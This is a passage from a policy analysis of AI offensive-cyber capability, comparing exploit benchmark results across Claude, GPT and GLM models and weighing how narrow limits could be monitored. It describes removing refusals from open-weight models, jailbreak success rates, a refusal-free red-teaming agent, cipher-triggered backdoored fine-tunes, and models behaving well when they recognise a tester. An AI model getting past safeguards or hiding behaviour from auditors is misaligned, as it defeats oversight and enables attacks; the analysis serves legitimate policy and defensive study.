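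The system cards differ on one number in the table, the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 found flaws. The Opus 5 card gives 38.5%, while the Mythos 5 card gives 61.5%. These add up to exactly 100%, so 38.5% is probably the share on which Opus 4.8 found nothing. Opus 5 closed nearly all of the gap whichever figure is right.

The results partly support both answers. Opus 5 finds flaws as well as Mythos 5, as we would expect if offensive skill could not be separated from coding skill. It is clearly worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them, as we would expect if the two could be separated, but it is far better at this than Opus 4.8, apparently without having been trained to do it.

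Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. There are so few top OSS-Fuzz scores that two equally good models would differ by this much by chance about one time in 20. The Firefox gap is much larger, but Mythos Preview's successes on that test came almost entirely from the same two bugs, so the 250 trials may measure skill at only a few exploits.

### Where Opus 5 falls behind

The Firefox test also gives partial credit for gaining control of the processor's registers. Opus 4.8 got at least that far in 172 of the 250 trials, Opus 5 in 218 and Mythos 5 in 225. Opus 4.8 went on to build a full exploit in 13% of those trials, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%. Almost all of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 therefore arises after the model has corrupted the browser's memory, in the part of hacking that ordinary programmers need least.

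General reliability could still explain much of the improvement. If an exploit took ten independent steps, a model with a 13% success rate would get each step right about 81% of the time. A 60% success rate would require 95% per step, and a 98% success rate would require 99.8%. We might expect a generally better model to improve from 81% to 95% per step, but the rise from 95% to 99.8% is harder to explain that way because Mythos 5 is not generally better than Opus 5.

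A small part of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may come from persistence. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit. Anthropic ran it both normally and with a prompt, sent whenever the model stopped early, telling it to keep trying. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 points normally and 10.14 with the prompt, while Mythos 5 went from 10.44 to about 10.8, which narrowed the gap by roughly a fifth. An attacker can easily add such a prompt to a scaffold.

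### What else could explain the gap

The comparison assumes that Mythos 5 had cyber training, which the public evidence doesn't establish. The cyber section of the Opus 5 card opens by saying that Anthropic didn't deliberately train the model on cyber tasks. The same section of the Mythos 5.1 card opens without any such statement, which is weak evidence that the two models were trained differently.

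Mythos Preview poses a bigger problem, because Anthropic says it did not explicitly train that model to hack either. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that Mythos Preview produced a full Firefox exploit in 177 of 250 trials (70.8%), slightly fewer than Anthropic first announced. Opus 5 succeeded in 46 fewer trials, even though it ranks higher on Anthropic's general index. Mythos 5 succeeded in 90 more trials than Opus 5, so a model with no explicit cyber training already had about half of that lead.

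On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview reached the top score on 12 targets, one fewer than Mythos 5, so there is almost no gap for later cyber training to explain. The results differ on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points, slightly below Opus 5.

The wording may explain this. "Did not explicitly train" could describe a model whose training environments happened to include some security tasks, as Moonshot's did before it removed them. Anthropic says it intentionally avoided such tasks for Opus 5. If Anthropic meant this distinction, Mythos Preview may have had incidental cyber practice, and Opus 5 may have had less or none.

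Opus 5's weaker cyber offence may also be due to its size. The Mythos models cost more to use than the Opus models, which suggests they are larger, and larger models may retain more of the obscure details of how programs arrange their memory. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's weaker offence only partly to the training Anthropic avoided. He also thinks most tasks don't need a model as big as Mythos. Exploitation may be one of the few tasks that do.

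Comparisons that start from the same model avoid confounding by model size. In OpenAI's cyber fine-tunes and Moonshot's filtering test, cyber training added about 6 to 14 percentage points to exploitation scores. Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by 36 points on Firefox. Cyber training probably explains only part of that lead, though the comparison is loose because the tests differ.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern as Anthropic's. Specialised training raised GPT-5.5's score much more on ExploitGym, which requires a full exploit, than on CyberGym, which only requires triggering the flaw. This is partly because CyberGym scores were already high and had less room to improve. Even so, results from two companies suggest that cyber training helps most with exploitation.

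Opus 5 doesn't seem to have lost any coding ability, which is the most encouraging finding for supporters of narrow limits. It matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests, so a developer can apparently leave out deliberate cyber training and still have one of the best coding models.

### The attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7, released before Opus 4.8, by trying to reduce its cyber skill selectively during training. Suppressing a skill that general training produces by itself is harder than leaving out cyber practice. It is also closer to what a government would want if the skill mostly comes from general training.

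The results of this attempt are hard to judge without a normally trained version of Opus 4.7 for comparison. Comparisons with other models help only a little. According to gentic.news, Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert hacking-competition tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%. If Anthropic's method had removed most of Opus 4.7's offensive skill, the model would presumably have been much further behind.

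Mythos Preview scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.7 on the same cyber tasks. Anthropic also rates Mythos Preview higher on the general index, at 158.3 compared with 154.1, so Opus 4.7's lower cyber score may just reflect a weaker model overall.

Anthropic's later use of Opus 4.7 suggests that the model remained a competent attacker. To test Fable 5's safeguards, the company built an automated attacker, or red-teaming agent, around a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse requests. The agent had to get Fable 5 to perform tasks such as exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic had designed these tasks so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them.

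Some of the tasks were fairly simple, and the selective training may have reduced more advanced skills that the tasks didn't cover. But a government would probably not be satisfied with a reduction that left a model able to write ransomware.

### By-product or targeted training

AISI has made the clearest outside case that offensive skill can't be separated from coding skill. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. According to gentic.news, AISI takes such results as evidence that attack skill is emerging as a by-product of general advances in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

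The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues instead that targeted post-training explains the jump in cyber skill. If he is right, narrow limits could work, because a developer that stopped such training would get models that are worse at hacking without giving up general progress.

Similar hacking scores from two companies' models don't show whether hacking skill comes with general ability. The scores could be close because the models are similarly able overall, or because both companies trained on similar hacking tasks. AISI can't tell which, because it sees how a model behaves but not what its developer trained it on.

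Timing may also partly explain the tie. Epoch AI points out that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The April version that Anthropic's partners received was much stronger at exploitation. AISI later found that Mythos 5, which it rated about equal to Mythos Preview, outperformed GPT-5.5 on its expert tasks.

Anthropic's two Opus models provide better evidence that offensive skill is a by-product of general coding ability. From one model to the next, full exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench, and Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train either model in cyber skills. Targeted post-training can't explain that rise unless Anthropic is wrong about this or ordinary coding environments contain far more security work than the company realises.

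Millidge's explanation is more convincing for the gap that remained. Exploitation is unusually well suited to training by trial and reward, so targeted training should improve it more than other skills. Exploitation is also where Mythos 5 leads Opus 5. But Mythos Preview's results fit his explanation poorly if Anthropic's description of that model's training is complete.

General progress probably explains most of the increase in exploitation skill since early 2026, and practice on security tasks, planned or incidental, probably adds a smaller amount. This estimate relies heavily on one company's statements about its own training. A developer also benefits from saying it did not train a model to hack, because that makes the skill look unavoidable.

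### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview treats discovery and exploitation separately, which helps explain why people disagreed about how big the jump was. Epoch's index mostly measures exploitation. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the effort, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing.

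Two examples support this more sceptical view. The security start-up AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several other AI scanners, which may have left few flaws to find.

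Other evidence suggests a real improvement. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both had the source code. But Opus 4.6 was an older model, so general progress may account for much of the difference.

Anthropic's test results are consistent with Epoch's review. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1% of the known flaws and Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%, a much smaller gap than the tenfold difference in Firefox exploits. Opus 5 then matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. The ability to find flaws therefore looks nearly inseparable from coding ability, which supports Stamos and colleagues' point about recognising insecure code.

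Exploitation is the better target for a narrow limit, but defenders use it too. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. It is also better at judging how serious a flaw is, which helps a company decide what to fix first. If a model found flaws but exploited them poorly, defenders would get a longer list of suspected flaws and have to check more of them themselves.

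Even a specialised model doesn't turn every flaw into an exploit. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that raise an attacker's privileges. Many flaws can't be exploited. Wang and colleagues privately told Epoch AI that they estimated 60% to 70% of the flaws in ExploitGym could be exploited.

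### Attacks that need no new exploit

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 mostly disappears once the attacker is inside a network. AISI ran both models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. The ranges contain weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

An early version of Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network. Mythos 5 succeeded in six, but the difference is too small to mean much. A harder range, Doing Life, adds antivirus software and other basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had access to them.

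Many real attacks use a stolen password or an unpatched server. These attacks require patience and good troubleshooting more than skill at exploiting memory bugs, and a coding agent needs the same qualities to fix a broken build. Leaving out exploit training may therefore do little to stop them.

The institute's ranges had no defenders responding to the attack, however, and the results for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 differ more on CyScenarioBench, a test built by Irregular. Its simulated networks have employees who vary in how careful they are and monitoring that responds to intruders. Mythos 5 completed 47.0% of the attacks and Opus 5 completed 33.7%, so Mythos 5's advantage may be greater when defenses respond to the attack. Anthropic used only nine challenges from the benchmark, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the difference.

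### Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5

In later models, exploitation skill and general ability have improved at different rates. Mythos 5.1 scored about 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, well within the margin of error. But it produced 222 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 132 for Mythos 5, and succeeded in 245 of the 250 Firefox trials. Its rate of finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz hardly changed, at 78.7%.

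Exploitation improved a lot while the general index barely moved, which shouldn't have happened if both skills came only from general ability. The simplest explanation is that something in the newer model's training helped with exploitation in particular. It may not have been cyber tasks, since better practice at long, exacting tasks of any kind could have a similar effect.

The flat results for finding flaws may reflect the test more than the models. Three models in a row scored close to 80% on OSS-Fuzz, which could mean that the remaining targets are unusually hard or have no flaw within reach. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found the November model better at discovering vulnerabilities, so the models' ability to find flaws had probably not reached its limit.

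Opus 5.5 is the most important of the newer models for this question. Anthropic released it on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it level on most work with Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 system card. The Opus line had caught up with the Mythos line at exploitation as well as at finding flaws.

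It isn't clear whether Opus 5.5 had cyber training. If Anthropic left cyber tasks out again, general progress closed the whole gap in two months, and a pledge not to train on exploitation would delay offensive skill by little more than that. If Anthropic put the tasks back in, that may be why the gap closed, and a pledge that every developer kept might have preserved the gap for longer.

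## How quickly could the restricted part be rebuilt?

If developers withhold a scaffold, a fine-tune or a kind of training, an attacker can either build a replacement or wait for a general model that anyone can download and that is good enough without the missing part. The value of the limit is roughly the time the quicker route takes, plus the money and skilled people it requires.

### What $36 of computing added in 2025

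*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a very small budget. The hypothetical attacker has an open-weight model and a basic scaffold, but no expert help and no stronger model to learn from. The only feedback is whether an attempt worked, which is usually obvious in hacking.

The researchers compared what five kinds of change could achieve with eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, which cost less than $36. The changes were more attempts at a task, longer attempts, instructions that the model revises after it fails, fine-tuning on the model's own successes, and a workflow that the model redesigns.

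The test was InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles in a single attempt. The best result within the budget was more than 40% higher, an increase from about 21 puzzles to at least 29. Revising the instructions helped most. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs also helped with unfamiliar puzzles, although longer training made the model's attempts less varied.

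The puzzles were easy and the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, dates from 2024, so the gain may not be the same size for current models and real targets. Some of the gain comes from retries, because the 58% score is for one attempt and the improved score is for several. An attacker can retry freely on a private copy of a program, but a live system may lock the account or alert a defender. With only one chance, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which took more computing in the experiments. However, the researchers used simple methods, and a real attacker could add better tools and some expertise.

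I would trust the price more than the percentage. This agent gained more than 20 points for $36, which is a problem for the hypothetical rule restricting fine-tunes that gain ten points over their base model. The most effective change did not alter the model's parameters, so there was no fine-tune to restrict.

### Whether scaffolds still matter

The Mythos Preview tests needed little special tooling. Carlini and colleagues ran the model in Claude Code with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old bug that lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to write an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

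A control on attack scaffolds would have withheld very little from anyone with that model. It is less clear whether scaffolds generally matter less as models improve. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mozilla's sudden success at finding bugs both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering and combining them. AISLE claimed in June that its agent system was beating Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Shi and colleagues' two scaffolds also gave very different results with the same model.

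Running the same scaffolds with a weak model and a strong one would show whether scaffolds make less difference to stronger models. Anthropic's prompt to keep trying on ExploitBench is a small test of this kind. It helped Opus 5 slightly more than the stronger Mythos 5, which suggests that they do, but one prompt is weak evidence.

Using more tokens per task may improve performance more than redesigning the scaffold. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the model could handle tasks that take humans 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. Lyptus found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget produced a gain equal to about ten months of progress. Controls on tools don't affect how many tokens an attacker buys.

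A competent programmer with a coding model could probably write a usable attack scaffold in a week or two. A polished commercial platform would take longer, though many attackers could manage without one.

### Retraining an open-weight model

Refusals are cheap to remove. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Many attackers wouldn't need to remove them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

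Adding skill takes longer. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The two models came out about two months apart. Vonk reports that on 100 tasks that require taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 scored 0%, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%.

Two months is therefore a reasonable guess at how long a good laboratory needs to add serious exploitation skill to an existing model. The real figure could be longer, since Z.ai may have started the work before it released GLM-5.2. Z.ai calls the skill emergent, whereas Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as fine-tuning their open models for cyber tasks. If Z.ai is right, the two months are how long general post-training took, and a ban on cyber training might not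 have prevented the gain.

Attackers still have to get a capable model to work against a particular target. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) spent more than $100,000 on research against Firefox, including experiments to build a realistic offline copy of its environment. After that, GLM-5.3 could attack each new release for about $1,000. It compromised all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

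The preparation cost more than $16,000 per release, averaged over six releases. Anyone who obtained the finished set-up would pay only the $1,000. But the team spent about the same amount on Chrome and failed, so preparation doesn't guarantee success.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who can't get past a hosted model's checks or train an equally strong model must wait for an open-weight equivalent. The wait is short for general ability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

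Most estimates for cyber tasks are longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks, but on a simulated company network it got only as far as one nearly seven months older. Lyptus measured a gap of 5.7 months. The newest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* from October, places GLM-5.3 where closed models stood six to seven months earlier.

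Exploitation looked like an exception for a while. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 targets, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. But GLM-5.3, which came out later, built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3, built 56.

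GLM-5.3 had caught up with a former leader, however, and Mythos 5 had already built more than twice as many exploits on the same benchmark. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leaders.

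These figures are biased in both directions. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies often take months to release a finished model, which makes Chinese models look closer than they are. For example, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. *How far behind are open models?* describes an error that can make the lag look longer. The first model to pass a given score is often partly lucky, and benchmarks usually include more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

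It also distinguishes past lags from future ones. A six-month lag means that today's best open model matches a closed model from six months ago, but today's best closed model may stay ahead for more or less than six months.

An attacker might also shorten the wait by spending more. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the Claude models it matched, so the same money buys nearly twice as many attempts. But more computing can't always replace a better model. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the network's 32 steps and then stalled.

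### Months gained and flaws patched

Suppose a company releases a hosted model that can break into systems no open-weight model can, and an attacker wants the same skill. Open-weight models are six months behind. Assume, generously, that all developers obey the limits, including the developer of the open-weight model the attacker is waiting for.

The table estimates how much time each limit adds and how many flaws one software maker could fix in that time. It uses two monthly fix rates from CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 30 a month over the previous 14 months.

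| Limit on | The attacker's way round it | Months added | Fixes at 30 a month | Fixes at 423 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hosted model | Wait for an open-weight equal | 6 | 180 | 2,538 |
| Cyber training | Repeat it on the open-weight model | 2 | 60 | 846 |
| Removing refusals | Retrain the open-weight model | 0.25 | 8 | 106 |
| Attack scaffolds | Write one during the six months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

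The limit on scaffolds adds no delay here because the attacker can write one while waiting. If the hosted model were available to everyone without safeguards, the limit would delay the attacker by the week or two it takes to write a scaffold. Retraining can't start until the open weights are out. Even so, two months is probably an overestimate for a group that has collected its training tasks in advance, and the group can skip retraining if a stronger open model comes out first.

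If the lag stays at six months, defenders will have each new level of skill for six months before most attackers get it.

How much the delay helps depends more on how quickly software makers fix bugs than on its exact length. At its April rate, Mozilla could fix more bugs in the two months provided by a training limit than it could in six months at its old rate. Few software makers have Mozilla's staff, though, and Mozilla may not find 423 bugs to fix every month. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by the time GLM-5.3 came out. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

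Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. A maintainer who needs all 135 days will finish a patch within a six-month delay but not a two-month one. A short delay may therefore end while most of the flaws defenders have found are still unpatched.

A published fix also doesn't protect anyone until it is installed. Ament and colleagues' attacks started from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which still leaves more than enough time for a 12-hour attack. Keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship would help, but this is harder for open-source projects, which develop in public.

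### Criminals, small states and major powers

Cost alone won't stop the larger criminal groups. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware victims pay attackers over a billion dollars a year, which is far more than any sum in this section. Criminals are more likely to lack people who can run a training project, so they mostly have to wait for an open-weight model that already has the skill. When one is released with weak safeguards, the delay ends for all of them at about the same time.

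A limit on one skill may also matter less to criminals than the exploit tests suggest. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of them back, and that a privately run agent could help them with many tasks at once. The public evidence of harm is still thin. Blanco (2026) relays in *GLM-5.3* the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. This is somewhat reassuring, but a month is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran. Axios also mentions that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August.

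A small state can hire engineers and rent chips, so it could probably repeat the cyber training within months. It could also prepare its scaffold and practice tasks early and start work on the day a better open-weight model appears. It can't train a frontier model of its own, so the lag between frontier and open-weight models limits it almost as much as it limits criminals. Customer checks on hosted models and controls on commercial attack platforms therefore delay it somewhat, while a ban on removing refusals delays it by perhaps a week.

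The companies that train these models are based in the United States and China, so the open-weight lag is a poor guide to what those two governments can do. If Z.ai could improve GLM-5.2 that much in about two months, a Chinese agency with access to a similar model could presumably order the same work in secret. A shortage of chips might hold China back for longer. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that the country lacked the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. But a restriction on chips is not a narrow limit, and a narrow limit delays a major power only for as long as its government chooses to obey it.

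## What could outside monitors see?

If a government can break a narrow limit whenever it chooses, its rivals will want to check whether it is complying. Their ability to detect a violation depends on what traces it leaves, who holds those traces, and whether lawful work leaves similar ones.

| Limit on | Trace of a violation | Who holds it | Lawful activity that looks the same | Access an inspector would need |
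|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tools | Source code, sales records, activity on attacked networks | Vendors, buyers, victims | Authorised penetration testing | A copy of the tool and the vendor's customer list |
| Cyber fine-tunes | Training data, the changed model, a little computing | Whoever trained it, or a fine-tuning service | Training for defence, or harmless training that weakens refusals | The model before and after, and the training data |
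| Exploit data and training environments | Datasets, reward code, training logs | The developer and its suppliers | Training models to find and fix flaws, or testing them | All the training data and code |
| Commercial deployment | Customer records, prompts, the agent's commands | The provider | Authorised penetration testing, incident response | The provider's logs, and answers from the owners of the targets |
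| State use | Orders, approval records, agent logs, activity on the target | The agency, though the victim has the last of these | The same operation with a person's approval | Classified records of the operation |

Limits on commercial deployment are the easiest to monitor, because one company holds most of the evidence and already has reasons to keep it. The other limits are harder to monitor, mostly because the people who hold the evidence are often the ones who broke the rule.

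### Records that companies already keep

A company that hosts a model can record who sent each request, what the model answered and which commands an agent ran. Anthropic used what it could see of its customers' activity to stop the 2025 espionage campaign. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that storing a large model's inputs and outputs adds around 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. The main obstacle is privacy, so they suggest storing only a random sample, or letting large customers keep their own records until an inspector asks for them.

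A foreign inspector would also want to know that the company hasn't edited its logs. The company could send the inspector a hash of each record as soon as it's created, which is a short code computed from the record that changes if anyone alters it. The inspector could then pick some hashes at random, ask for the matching records, and check that they still produce the same hashes. This would expose later editing, but not activity that the company never logged.

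Cloud companies that rent out bare chips know much less. They can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so they could start reporting large training runs fairly soon. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines national laws that would require cloud companies and AI laboratories to keep tamper-evident records. A joint US-Chinese body would compare those records with chip inventories. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a global network that would also use power-grid data, chip exports and patterns in cloud traffic.

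These signals show the size of a job much better than its purpose. A cloud company may be able to tell training from ordinary use, but Baker and colleagues consider that distinction too coarse for most rules, partly because developers increasingly run models to generate training data. The distinction would be especially unhelpful for cyber training, because a model that learns by trial and reward spends much of its time attempting tasks, and the chips draw about the same power whether the task is to repair a server or to break into it.

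### Why small fine-tunes escape compute monitoring

Most of the literature on verifying AI agreements is about computing power, because chips are expensive, specialised and hard to hide in large numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets three goals: locating the chips, showing that nobody is using them for a large training run, and checking that the results of model tests are authentic. Meeting the first two would do little to help monitors detect that someone had fine-tuned a model for cyber tasks.

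Baker and colleagues count AI development as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A thousand chips running for two months is 60,000 chip-days. ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned each of their security models in less than two days on one chip, which is about 30,000 times less chip time.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would set a much lower threshold for monitoring training, 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach that threshold. ElZemity and colleagues' dataset has about 55,000 examples. If these average 500 tokens each, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 12 minutes on the same 16 chips. Even a hundred passes through the dataset would stay well below the threshold.

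Governments could lower the threshold, but they would soon be monitoring ordinary consumers. Baker and colleagues note that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 AI chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. Fine-tuning a model for cyber tasks may take only one chip. An attack scaffold needs no training, so chip monitoring would miss it.

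Larger cyber training runs are easier to detect. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token reaches 10²² FLOP after about 42 billion tokens, and extended training of a strong general model on exploitation might well exceed that. Before a run that large, the draft treaty would require the developer to give inspectors access to all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. A treaty written to prevent superintelligence could help enforce a limit on exploit training at the largest laboratories, but it would miss the small fine-tunes that anyone can make.

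### Audits of training records

An auditor can check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of the run. The developer hands over saved copies of the model from different points in training, together with the data and code it says it used between them. The auditor starts from one copy, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy. If they match, the declared data probably produced the change.

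The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the origin of training data among what monitors could check now or soon. This seems optimistic for exploit data. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break a rule about all the data with little computing. A few thousand exploitation tasks could easily fit in the remaining 10%. Researchers also still need tests that detect data and code designed to fool such audits.

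Developers and governments regard training data as a valuable secret. An inspector could check the data without reading it by running the check on a computer that both sides have secured and seeing only whether the data passed. This works well when the rule is a number, such as a cap on FLOP. But the record of the FreeBSD flaw could train a model to fix the server or to attack it, so checking for offensive data requires a judgement that reasonable people could dispute. A developer whose data failed would soon want to see the reasons, and so would an accuser if the data passed.

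Hardware could make declarations more trustworthy. Security features in chips could record what the chips run, devices on the cables between chips could copy the data that passes through, and power meters could show whether declared jobs account for all the electricity used. None of this is ready for use against a determined state. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected secure on-chip checks to need two to five more years of development, and proposed relying on inspectors with physical access to the chips until then. Even perfect hardware would show only what a monitored chip did, so someone would still have to decide whether the training data was offensive.

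### Tests of released models

Testing is the most mature technical method. AISI and CAISI already measure how well models hack, and an outside institute could enforce a rule about refusals or measured gain by running such tests regularly.

The dispute over Mythos Preview showed that a test can't reliably reveal how a model acquired its skill. Baker and colleagues add that tests of public products miss models that a developer uses privately, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester's account and make the model behave acceptably during the test.

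A developer can also hide what a fine-tuned model does. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied eight ways of fine-tuning a model to give harmful answers. In one, the model learned a cipher. It behaved safely when asked a harmful question in plain English, but answered the same question when it was written in the cipher.

An AI auditor caught the eight attacks more often when it had more access. While wrongly flagging 1% of audits of harmless models, it caught the attacks 19.4% of the time with a standard set of harmful requests to run on the models, and 23.1% with only the training data. With the data, the models before and after fine-tuning, and tools for designing its own tests, it caught them 56.2% of the time. An inspector who can only question the finished model is therefore at a serious disadvantage, especially if the developer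 has hidden the skill behind a secret phrase.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose fine-tuning services run a million jobs a year and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are prohibited. A detector catches 95% of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. Most of the alarms are false, even though the detector is quite accurate, because permitted jobs outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to one.

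Egler and colleagues' auditor would do worse. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 10,550 jobs, of which 562, or about 5%, would be prohibited. That share could be even lower, because the false-alarm rate comes from one mistake in 100 audits of five harmless models, which is too little evidence to predict the rate across a million jobs.

A large company could handle this many alarms. If an analyst needed an hour for each of the 10,940 alarms in the first example, six people could review them all in about a year. The company already has the data and can ask the customer for an explanation.

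Governments would find the same numbers much harder to handle. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) a year in any one country. If inspectors picked 20 alarms at random, they would find fewer than two of the 1,000 violations and accuse about 18 innocent developers.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. If two independent detectors of the same quality both had to agree, they would be right about 90% of the time and would still catch 90% of violations. In practice they would probably share many mistakes. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their false alarms to real weaknesses that harmless fine-tuning accidentally caused, and a second detector might flag those too.

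Monitors could also check only the jobs that involve security material. If all 1,000 violations were among 20,000 such jobs, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. But a violator who knew about this filter would use data that looked unrelated to security, and monitors would have no job to check if someone trained an open-weight model at home.

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. That year's treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection to monitor.

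### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes quickly, because these need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee could visit the inspectors privately for the same length of time, so that employers couldn't tell who had reported something. Scher and colleagues would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families, interviews with researchers, and auditors from the US and China inside high-risk organisations.

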